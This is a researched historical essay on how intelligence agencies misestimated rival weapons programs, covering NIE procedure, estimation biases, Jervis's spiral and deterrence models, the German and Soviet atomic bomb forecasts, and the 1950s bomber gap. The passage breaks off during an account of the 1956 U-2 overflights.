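# Historical Misestimates of Rival Weapons Programs and Their Policy Consequences

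## How governments estimate a rival's weapons

Governments often build their most dangerous weapons in secret, so their rivals have to estimate their progress from outside. Based on these estimates, states have started weapons programs, gone to war, or decided that they had nothing to worry about. The estimates have often been badly wrong, some too high and others too low. In the late 1950s, US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by a date when it turned out to have four. A large Soviet biological weapons program ran for years before outsiders understood its scale. Most of the well-documented cases involve American estimates, largely because the United States has declassified so many of them, so other governments did not necessarily do better. US officials now make similar judgments about China's progress in artificial intelligence.

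### The National Intelligence Estimate

The most formal American estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question that matters to policy. General Walter Bedell Smith, who became head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in October 1950, created the series and set a procedure that is still followed in outline. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, describes the steps in essays collected in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*. A committee of intelligence chiefs approved the subject. Kent's office then wrote "terms of reference", a list of questions the estimate had to answer, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. Each agency sent in a written contribution, the office turned these into a draft, and the agencies' representatives debated it before the chiefs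 settled the text. If an agency still disagreed, the estimate noted its dissent and the reasons. The process could produce about one full estimate a week.

The dissent usually appeared in a footnote, though it was more important than that placement suggests. The director controlled the main text. The other chiefs could try to persuade the director, but even a clear majority could not outvote the director, so a reader who skipped the footnotes might never learn that most of the agencies disagreed. The text did not always give the director's real opinion either. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best, 2010), a guide for members of Congress, cites a former deputy director's recollection that William Casey, director in the 1980s, more than once approved an estimate while privately telling policymakers that he disagreed with it.

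The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, has produced the estimates since 1979. A 2004 reform placed it in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The law that Best quoted in 2010 called for alternative views only when the Council thought them appropriate, but the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section now requires them without that condition. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, describes staff cuts at the Council and the departure of several of its senior people in the summer of 2026. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025 and has only recently resumed work on some of them.

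An NIE describes only the foreign side and does not compare a rival's forces with American ones, so politicians who announced a "gap" had made that comparison themselves. Agreement among the agencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies that have all read the same few reports will tend to agree for that reason alone. Best quotes a 2004 internal review which found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the same analysts who wrote the earlier papers it draws on, and that little outside knowledge gets in.

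### What the sources can show

Photographs from aircraft and satellites are the best evidence for anything large that stands outdoors. An analyst can count bombers on an airfield or measure the floor area of a factory. But photographs don't show what is under a roof, and the camera has to be pointed at the right place, which was a serious difficulty in a country the size of the Soviet Union. Photographs are also poor evidence of a plant's purpose if it is dual-use, meaning it could serve civilian or military ends. For example, a fermentation hall that makes vaccine may look much like one that makes anthrax.

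Test monitoring, the tracking of a rival's trial launches by radar and radio receivers, reveals more about a missile's capabilities than about how many the rival has. In February 1961 Kent dictated a briefing note, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), on what the CIA had learned about the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach another continent. From test flights and photographs of the test range, analysts could determine with reasonable confidence the missile's range, its propulsion and guidance, and the likely weight of its nosecone. Kent called the evidence on how many the Soviet Union had built and deployed "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the estimators gave them because the missile was so important. Policymakers often most want figures for the weapons that a rival tries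 hardest to hide.

Intercepted signals can reveal things that photographs cannot, such as an order or a complaint about a late delivery. But governments must break or evade a rival's codes to get them, and the people talking may be misinformed or lying to their superiors. Defectors and other human sources can explain what a building is for, but they usually know only their own part of a program, and only up to the day they left. Some have also learned that they are better received when their stories are more alarming. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, lists German scientists returning from the Soviet Union and a few knowledgeable defectors among the early sources on Soviet missiles. Both groups could describe the research they had seen, but that was not enough to establish what the leadership would order next.

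Inspectors on the ground are the only outsiders who can enter a facility, take samples and ask to see the accounts. But they can go only where a treaty or a defeated government lets them, and a clean report on the declared sites does not rule out weapons work at undeclared ones. Open publications, finally, cost little to collect and are easy to underrate. Scientific papers can reveal who is competent at what, and a group of scientists who abruptly stop publishing may have moved to secret work, although they may also have retired.

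### Four different questions

A phrase like "the Soviet missile threat" can refer to what weapons a rival has now, what it could build, what it will build, and how it intends to use them. Each is estimated from different evidence and is prone to different kinds of error.

Estimating what a rival has now is in principle a matter of counting, but the counts can be uncertain. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the size of his armed forces as 3,624,000. The NIE then in force put it at 4,325,000, and Garthoff recounts that some in the CIA suspected Khrushchev was right. Estimating capability, or what a rival could build, means assessing its factories, materials, skilled people and time. Projecting what it will build is much harder than counting, because spies cannot find out how many missiles a rival will order if its leaders have not yet decided. Garthoff complains that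 American estimators nearly always treated Soviet plans as if they were already fixed and only had to be discovered, when the plans depended partly on what the United States did.

A rival's intentions are even harder to estimate. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cites a historian's remark that in the 1870s, when the British cabinet greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions, even its most anti-Russian member would have been reassured by reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis adds that if a government knew its rival could read such telegrams, it could write them to deceive, and then nobody should believe them.

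Problems arise when governments treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. In April 1950 NSC 68, the paper that set American strategy for the early Cold War, adopted the CIA's estimate of Soviet capability, 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and made that the new year of greatest danger. According to Garthoff, it ignored the CIA's accompanying, more moderate judgment of Soviet intentions, which was that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The intelligence offices of the military and the State Department had all dissented from that judgment, and within two months the CIA dropped it under pressure.

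### Filling the gaps

When evidence runs out, estimators have to make assumptions. One habit is mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival will do what one's own side would do in its place. An American officer who believes that a great power needs a large bomber force will expect Moscow to want one too. Garthoff blames the inflated bomber estimates of the 1950s partly on mistaken assumptions about Soviet military "requirements", and says the same estimators overestimated the growth of a Soviet aircraft carrier force. He gives no cause for the carrier error, but mirror-imaging may explain it, since the American navy had carriers.

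Mirror-imaging can also hide a threat. In September 1962, Kent's office judged it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba, as War on the Rocks recounts. American aircraft photographed missile sites there the next month. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) reexamined why the office had missed them. It is arguable how much mirror-imaging was to blame, but anyone who asked what a prudent American would do in Khrushchev's position would have made the same mistake.

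A worst-case estimate describes the most dangerous program that the evidence does not rule out. It is useful as long as everyone remembers that it is a worst case. But an estimate that combines several worst-case figures can be much less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose an analyst has to estimate the number of factories, their output and the share of missiles that work. For each, the analyst picks a value that the true figure has only a one in ten chance of reaching, which looks like ordinary caution on its own. If the three figures are independent, the chance that all of them are that high is one in a thousand.

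Rivals work against these estimates through denial, which means hiding a program from foreign observers, and deception, which means feeding them false signs about it. Because denial is routine, intelligence officers learn early on the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The rule is a sound warning against complacency but false as a general statement about evidence, and simple arithmetic shows where it fails.

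Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a secret program exists, and let *d* be the probability that a search would find it if it did. Assume for simplicity that a search never reports a program that is not there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the program exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

This example starts with a 50 percent probability, *p*, that the rival has the weapon. If a search had only a 10 percent chance of finding an existing weapon, an empty result lowers that probability to about 47 percent, and the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds well enough. If the search had a 90 percent chance, an empty result lowers the probability to about 9 percent. That is strong evidence of absence, so applying the rule would be an error.

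The estimate therefore depends on *d*, which is easy to abuse. An analyst convinced that a rival is very good at hiding its weapons can explain each failed search by better concealment, which keeps *d* close to zero no matter how hard anyone looks. No finding could then lower the estimate. The analyst will sometimes be right, since some programs are that well hidden. The only protection seems to be to write down before the search what a real program would have to leave visible, and then to count a failure to find those things as evidence against the program.

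### Why caution leans towards overestimates

Errors in the evidence would explain both overestimates and underestimates. A hypothetical example shows why cautious officials lean towards one of them. A minister of defense hears that a neighboring country may be building a submarine too quiet for existing sonar. New sonar would cost 1 billion dollars (*C*). If the submarine is real and the new sonar is not in place, the minister expects a loss of 20 billion dollars (*L*). The probability that the submarine is real is *p*, and we assume that the new sonar would prevent the loss completely.

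Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL* and preparing costs *C*, so preparing is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. With these figures, that means whenever *p* is above 5 percent. If the minister's analysts put the chance at 6 percent, the expected loss is 1.2 billion and the sonar is worth buying, even though the submarine probably does not exist. Across a hundred unrelated warnings of this kind, the minister would on average buy sonar against 94 submarines that did not exist, but the total cost would still be lower than the expected loss from ignoring every warning.

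This is a reasonable rule for making decisions, but it is easily confused with a way of estimating. The analysts should report "6 percent" and leave the minister to apply the rule. If they instead report that the submarine is probably real, because an underestimate could be catastrophic and an overestimate merely wasteful, they have made the minister's decision without saying so. Garthoff describes American estimators doing much the same. They hedged towards the most plausible worst case because they believed an overestimate would lead to nothing worse than "over insurance". A reader who then added his own safety margin would have allowed for the same risk twice.

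An overestimate can also harm particular people. Best notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, US intelligence assessments predicted at least six months of fighting and many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of those predictions. The war ended quickly, with relatively few American losses, and Sam Nunn, one of those senators, later said that the vote had damaged his credibility.

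The larger flaw in the calculation is that it ignores how the neighbor might respond. The neighbor may see the new sonar, fear for the submarines it already has, and respond with new weapons that cost the minister's country a further amount, *R*, to offset. Preparing now is then worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *C* + *R*. If *R* is 500 million, *C* + *R* is 1.5 billion, which exceeds the *pL* of 1.2 billion, so the minister should not buy the sonar. With these figures, any *R* above 200 million, a fifth of the sonar's price, reverses the answer. If *R* were 3 billion, preparing would make sense only if the chance that the submarine was real exceeded 20 percent.

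In practice officials have often left *R* out. Jervis reports Senator Henry Jackson's view, as his aide Richard Perle explained it, that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need them if the Russians were aggressive and would only waste money if they were not. That amounts to setting *R* at zero. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes an older case, a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain alone built a railway to Seistan, on the Persian and Afghan border, if Russia alone did, and if both did. Its author concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

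### Jervis's two models

*R* can be large, small or even negative, depending on the kind of rival one faces. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of this in the 1970s. In the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid. Each side arms to protect itself, the other reads this as a threat and arms in turn, and two states with bridgeable differences can end up in a war that neither wanted. In the deterrence model, the rival is looking for weakness. Restraint or concession persuades it that threats work, so it demands more, and it may not believe the warnings when the other side finally decides to stand firm. In the minister's calculation, *R* is a real cost under the spiral model but may be a saving under the deterrence model, since the sonar could persuade the neighbor not to bother with submarines at all.

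The two models therefore give opposite accounts of which mistake is the dangerous one.

| | After an overestimate | After an underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Spiral model** | The state arms, the rival takes fright and arms too, and the imagined threat becomes partly real | The state arms less, the rival has less to fear, and the mistake is cheap |
| **Deterrence model** | The state buys more than it needs, and the aggressor holds back | The state is unready or makes concessions, the rival pushes further, and war may follow |

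If an overestimate provokes the buildup it predicted, the estimate will look accurate to anyone studying past errors.

These predictions assume that a government that fears a rival will arm, but it may make concessions instead. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, appeasing a strong state is more dangerous than appeasing a weak one because the strong state is more likely to believe that its threats won the concession. Overestimating a rival's strength can therefore do harm under the deterrence model too, if it frightens a government into making concessions it could have refused.

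Jervis argues that disputes over which model applies are mostly not about theory but about what the rival wants, which is the hardest question to settle with evidence. He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China intervened, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility. Exceptions include the British belief in the 1930s that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement.

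Jervis also cautions that an arms race does not prove that two states are merely afraid of each other. American and Japanese hostility mounted throughout the 1930s in what looks like a spiral, but the threats revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States preferred to fight rather than allow it. When a government cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or merely afraid, Jervis recommends a policy that will not fail disastrously if the guess is wrong. Such a policy would be firm enough to discourage an aggressor and reassuring enough not to alarm a frightened state. He concedes that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

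## 1939 to 1949: the German bomb and the Soviet bomb

American officials overestimated the German atomic program and then underestimated the Soviet one. During the Second World War they feared that Germany was building a bomb, but it was not. After the war they expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split easily, and there are two practical ways to get one. A country can separate out uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Or it can run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and extract the plutonium chemically. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, did both at enormous cost.

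### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists in Britain and the United States, some of them refugees who had trained in Germany, had good reason to worry about what their former colleagues would do next. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. By mid-1940 it had also captured physics laboratories in Paris and Copenhagen, and a Norwegian plant, the world's only large source of heavy water, which some reactors need. American scientists pressed the government to find out more, and in 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, took over the task. Timothy McDonnell describes the scientists' alarm in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Vince Houghton's history of atomic intelligence.

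By then Germany had passed up its chance to build a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the decisions. In December 1941, with the invasion of Russia going badly, the army was ordered to drop research that would not produce results in time for the war, and it handed its uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concluded that a bomb was out of reach and backed the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research during the war and 2 billion on the V-2.

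Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker holds that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that they never tried, since nobody in the program worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had done that in a few days in 1940. This dispute matters little for judging the Allied estimate, because both sides agree that Germany never began an industrial program. Steury (2005) claims in an aside in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg was "on the verge" of a bomb when the Americans captured him, which fits neither account. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, had less than a quarter as much heavy water as the first American heavy-water reactor.

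The original fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might just have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an all-out effort by about mid-1940. But it was a mistake to hold on to the fear as evidence against it accumulated, some of it publicly available. American physicists had stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but German journals carried some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls reviewed the German literature from the first few years of the war and concluded that there was no crash program. British codebreakers, who read thousands of German messages, found no convincing sign of one either.

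Groves and his staff discounted all this. According to Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, they attributed the lack of evidence to good German security and the open publications to deception. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, also thought the surprising ignorance in a 1944 German paper might be a trick. Each suspicion was sensible, but together they explained away every sign that there was no program.

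The Allies settled the question of whether Germany would get a bomb only after invading Europe. The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers under Groves, followed the Allied armies, and in November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its members that Germany would not. Some people were not ready to rely on that finding. The next month Moe Berg, a former baseball player working as an American spy, took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg judged that Germany had no advanced program and did not shoot him.

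Rovner thinks the error was forgivable, because missing a real Nazi bomb would have been disastrous and chasing an imaginary one did little harm. The United States was already fighting to destroy the German regime, so it did not have to worry about provoking Germany.

### Why the Manhattan Project continued

The news from Strasbourg did not slow the Manhattan Project. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the U.S. government had spent too much to consider stopping and was still at war with Japan. McDonnell adds that concern about the Soviet Union soon replaced concern about Germany as the reason for the work.

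Groves may have been thinking of the Soviet Union earlier than that. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined the project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Hardly anyone else left. Some colleagues wanted to see whether the physics worked, some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of them had no moral scruples about the work.

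Rotblat may not have left purely for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British nationality, and the head of the British team wanted to remove its foreign members during a quarrel with Groves over French scientists.

The fear of a German bomb therefore helped to start a weapons program that continued after that fear had ended. It also did unexpected harm, because the American bomb led Stalin, rather than Germany, to respond, and in 1945 he ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. Haydn Belfield has since applied the episode to AI.

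### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb ranged from three years to never. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) and Steury record most of them. The official forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which did the CIA's analysis before the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) system existed.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
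|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck Committee, a group of Manhattan Project scientists | Within three or four years |
| November 1945 | Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate in chemistry | In three years |
| 1945 | General Groves | In 15 to 20 years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
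| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| *Actual test* | | *29 August 1949* |

President Truman doubted that the Soviets would ever build an atomic bomb. Groves told Congress that his own estimate of how long they would need might be wrong, but that it could then take them forty or fifty years.

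The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. The Air Force had already detected that test when a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September collected radioactive dust on its filters (Burr 2009). Truman announced the test on 23 September.

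Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been off by only a few months. That was true only of the date he had called remotely possible, which was about ten months too late, while the one he had called most probable was nearly four years too late.

### Why the forecasts were late

Western analysts could see very little of the Soviet program, so they estimated its pace from its supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, the Americans and British were buying up uranium elsewhere, and export controls held back refining equipment. They concluded that the program was severely short of uranium. But a country can use poor ore if it is willing to refine more of it, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

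Steury describes the evidence that should have changed their minds. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The monthly shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and no other use could explain shipments that large.

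In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium was evidence of two large plutonium-producing reactors. They believed the Soviets lacked the ore to supply such reactors, so they concluded that the program must be going badly. They could as easily have concluded that a country making so much calcium had found the ore to use it on. Shipping records soon showed the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and the analysts still did not change their forecast. But the CIA also had information that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the program's progress that summer.

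Groves based his own forecast on estimates from industry. In 1945 he and other officials asked executives whose companies had built the American plants how long the Soviets would need to copy them. The president of DuPont said a plutonium plant like Hanford would take at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated ten years for a plant like the one at Oak Ridge that separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers. Groves later wrote that the Oak Ridge blueprints alone would weigh more than 230 tons.

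Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls Groves's reasoning a classic case of mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do everything the Americans had done. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not require a copy of Oak Ridge, which had cost about three times as much as Hanford. Three hundred Los Alamos scientists had warned against this kind of reasoning in September 1945, arguing that another country could skip much of the experimenting now that everyone knew a bomb would work.

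Many Americans also doubted that science could thrive under a dictatorship. Soviet biology gave them some grounds, since the regime had suppressed genetics and imprisoned the country's leading geneticist, who died in captivity. Germany seemed to be another example. Its physics had turned out to be weaker than Americans had thought, and this became one reason they underestimated Soviet physics. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, blamed the German failure largely on Nazi dogma. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote in 1949 that the Soviet system had many of the same faults to a greater degree.

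Finally, the analysts did not account for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed bomb secrets to the Soviets, but as late as 1950 the CIA's analysts believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two. Without it, they might have tested in 1950 or 1951, still roughly two years or more before the CIA's most probable date. Spying therefore explains at most about half of the error.

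### Would central control have helped?

Houghton puts much of the blame on organization. Groves controlled all American atomic intelligence during the war, but afterwards the government split the work among rival agencies. The Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that other agencies refused to let the CIA coordinate them and that the CIA's own spies kept useful reports from its analysts.

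All three reviewers in the roundtable nevertheless reject the argument. McDonnell points out that Alsos could question German physicists because Allied armies had overrun their laboratories, and no reorganization would have put a similar team in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher argues that a central chief tends to impose his own bias, and Groves, the obvious candidate, expected the Soviet bomb to take up to twenty years. Rovner adds that central control would have helped only if some agency had held a better estimate that the others ignored, and Houghton finds no such estimate.

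The case of the Bitterfeld calcium supports the reviewers, because the analysts had the reports and misread them. Many of these analysts had come from Groves's wartime intelligence section. A stronger central office might have collected more intelligence, but there is little reason to think its analysts would have interpreted it better.

Some scientists outside the agencies, who had known Soviet physicists before the war, made better forecasts. Officials paid them little attention, partly because many of these scientists wanted international control of atomic energy. Officials had some reason to be suspicious, since predicting an early Soviet bomb made an agreement look more urgent. But Groves had a similar interest in predicting a late one, since that made the American monopoly look worth keeping, and officials listened to him.

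### What the error changed

The late date predicted for the Soviet bomb led Washington to neglect fairly little. The government was slow to rebuild its atomic intelligence, but it did not relax its weapons program. In July 1949, before the Soviet test, Truman commissioned a study on speeding up the production of atomic weapons. The Air Force had also begun work on its detection network in 1947, although by the CIA's forecast a Soviet test was still years away.

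The biggest missed opportunity may have been diplomatic. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, proposed international control of atomic energy on terms that the Soviets were almost certain to reject. Gallagher argues that Baruch saw no need to compromise because, like Groves, he thought the American monopoly would last. A more accurate forecast might have made him more flexible, but Stalin would probably not have accepted any deal. Even David Lilienthal, who helped to draft a milder plan, compared it to asking a man who had never jumped more than ten feet to jump twenty.

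In January 1950 Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The reviewers disagree about how much the Soviet test influenced him. Gallagher treats the debate over the hydrogen bomb as a response to the test. Most of the scientists on the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee opposed the weapon, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed a mutual pledge not to test one. McDonnell denies that the test or the intelligence failure drove the decision. He cites a study of atomic bomb production that Truman had commissioned in July 1949. The study concluded in October that the Soviet explosion made expansion more urgent, but it described the expansion as an extension of earlier plans. Because the study was about atomic bombs, it is weak evidence about the hydrogen bomb. McDonnell also says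 Truman worried that the Soviets might someday build a hydrogen bomb, which must have been easier to imagine once they had an atomic one.

The Soviet test also helped prompt the strategy paper NSC 68, which called for a huge increase in military spending. Even if the CIA had predicted the test to the month, the American monopoly would still have ended in August 1949. The arguments for rearmament and the hydrogen bomb would have been much the same, though officials might have debated them a year or two earlier and more calmly. The bomb itself, rather than the bad forecast, also made Stalin more confident when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South.

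The mistaken forecast of the Soviet bomb damaged the Office of Reports and Estimates, which had made it. Critics cited it more than any other specific failure, and the government abolished the office in late 1950. The surprise also fed a hunt for traitors, because many Americans found it easier to believe that the Soviets had stolen the bomb than that they were capable of building it themselves.

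The next estimates overstated Soviet capability instead. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States and fly their bombers home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

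## 1954 to 1958: the bomber gap

In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union could deliver an atomic bomb to the United States only by aircraft. In 1956 and 1957, US intelligence expected it to have 700 or 800 heavy bombers by the end of the decade. Politicians and journalists feared a Soviet lead, which they called the "bomber gap". The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 of one of its two heavy bomber models and kept about 100 of the other in service, while the US Air Force bought nearly 750 B-52s.

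The two Soviet aircraft were bombers that the West called the Bison and the Bear. The Bison was a four-engined jet that Americans compared with the B-52, and the Bear was a slower propeller-driven aircraft with a longer range.

### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period, traces the scare to a 1955 air display. Western observers had first seen the Bison at the 1954 May Day parade. At the display, apparently the same ten Bisons, probably all that existed, flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. The overestimate then grew in four steps.

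1. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 Bisons.
2. Some of any air force's planes are always under repair or otherwise unavailable. If only half could fly that day, 20 in the air meant up to 40 in all.
3. Forty Bisons about a year after the type first appeared implied a production rate of about three a month. Ten would have implied less than one.
4. Analysts expected production to speed up. In March 1956 they forecast that the Soviets would have built about 700 Bisons by mid-1959, with 400 of them in operational units. Starting from 40 in January 1956, the factories would have had to build nearly 16 a month.

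The forecast in the fourth step comes from a CIA National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). The forecast added 300 Bears, a bomber the Soviets had first shown in July 1955, when three flew at Moscow's Tushino airfield.

Accounts of the Bison display differ. The CIA history dates it to Aviation Day, in July, in one passage and to May Day in another. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) reports that ten Bears and Bisons passed the stand six times, so observers counted 60. A count below 60 fits the estimates better, because by the reasoning in the second step, 60 aircraft in the air would have meant about 120 in all, and the March 1956 estimate put the total at 75.

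The display explains less of the error than popular accounts suggest. It led to an estimate about four times the true number of Bisons, and the forecast was ten times that estimate. The first error soon shrank because the Soviets kept building bombers. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) reports that observers saw at least 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. By then an estimate of 40 Bisons was quite plausible, but the forecast of 400 was still far too high.

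### What the forecast was based on

In March 1956 the estimators acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete and that they had therefore relied partly on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that those leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, that for some years only bombers could do this, and that the Soviet Union would therefore build many bombers. They also engaged in mirror-imaging by expecting Soviet designers to follow the American path from the B-29 to the B-52.

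Estimates of the existing Soviet bomber force stayed at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears between January 1956 and May 1957. But the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957) forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote. To get from 40 Bisons to 500, the Soviets would have to add more than 10 a month, and the evidence showed them building two or three. The Army proposed ranges of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. Even the low ends of those ranges, 420 aircraft in total, were more than twice the force the Soviets ended up with.

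In March 1956 all the agencies warned in the main text that they could not be confident the Soviet Union would have the force they described. In January 1957 that warning appeared only in another footnote, added by the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff. The main text therefore gave a firmer forecast, although the evidence for it had weakened.

| Estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for 1959 | Heavy bombers forecast for 1960 |
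|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100, jets only | |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 700 | |
| Special NIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | | 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 250–450, with tankers | 400–600, with tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 (December 1958) | 100–150, with tankers | 100–200, with tankers |
| *Outcome* | *Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; a Bear force of about 100* | |

The 1954 forecast, which the analysts made before the display, was better than any of the next three.

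### Which bombers could reach the United States and return

Counting heavy bombers also exaggerated the danger, because many of them could not have attacked most of the United States and flown home. In July 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council about a new Soviet bomber with a range of 6,000 miles. According to Prologue (2009), Dulles said it could reach any point in the United States and return. But without refueling, a bomber with that range could return only from targets within 3,000 miles, and Washington is about 4,000 miles from the nearest corner of Siberia.

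The January 1957 estimate gave more careful range figures. A Bear carrying a 10,000-pound bomb could attack a target about 4,500 miles away and return. The equivalent distance was about 2,800 miles for a standard Bison and 1,700 for a Badger, the main Soviet medium jet bomber. One refueling in the air would extend the Bison's reach to about 3,800 miles, but the agencies knew of no tankers in Soviet units. Even the Bear would have had to start from bases in the Arctic or the far northwest or northeast of the Soviet Union to reach most American targets. The agencies therefore assumed that the Soviets would send 535 Badgers on one-way missions.

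By June 1959 the CIA's view of the Bison was less alarming. *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a CIA briefing for the National Security Council, described the Bear as the only Soviet bomber that could fly to the United States and back without refueling. Modified Bisons could reach most American targets with one refueling, but only about 12 were in service.

### What the U-2 photographed

President Eisenhower wanted better evidence, so in June 1956 he approved ten days of flights over the Soviet Union by the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew above 69,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters. The first flight, on 4 July, photographed the Leningrad shipyards and several major airfields where Bison bombers might be based. The next day, a second flight covered the Fili factory in Moscow, which built the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where the Soviets tested it. Three more flights followed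 on 9 and 10 July. The Soviet Union then protested, and Eisenhower stopped the flights.

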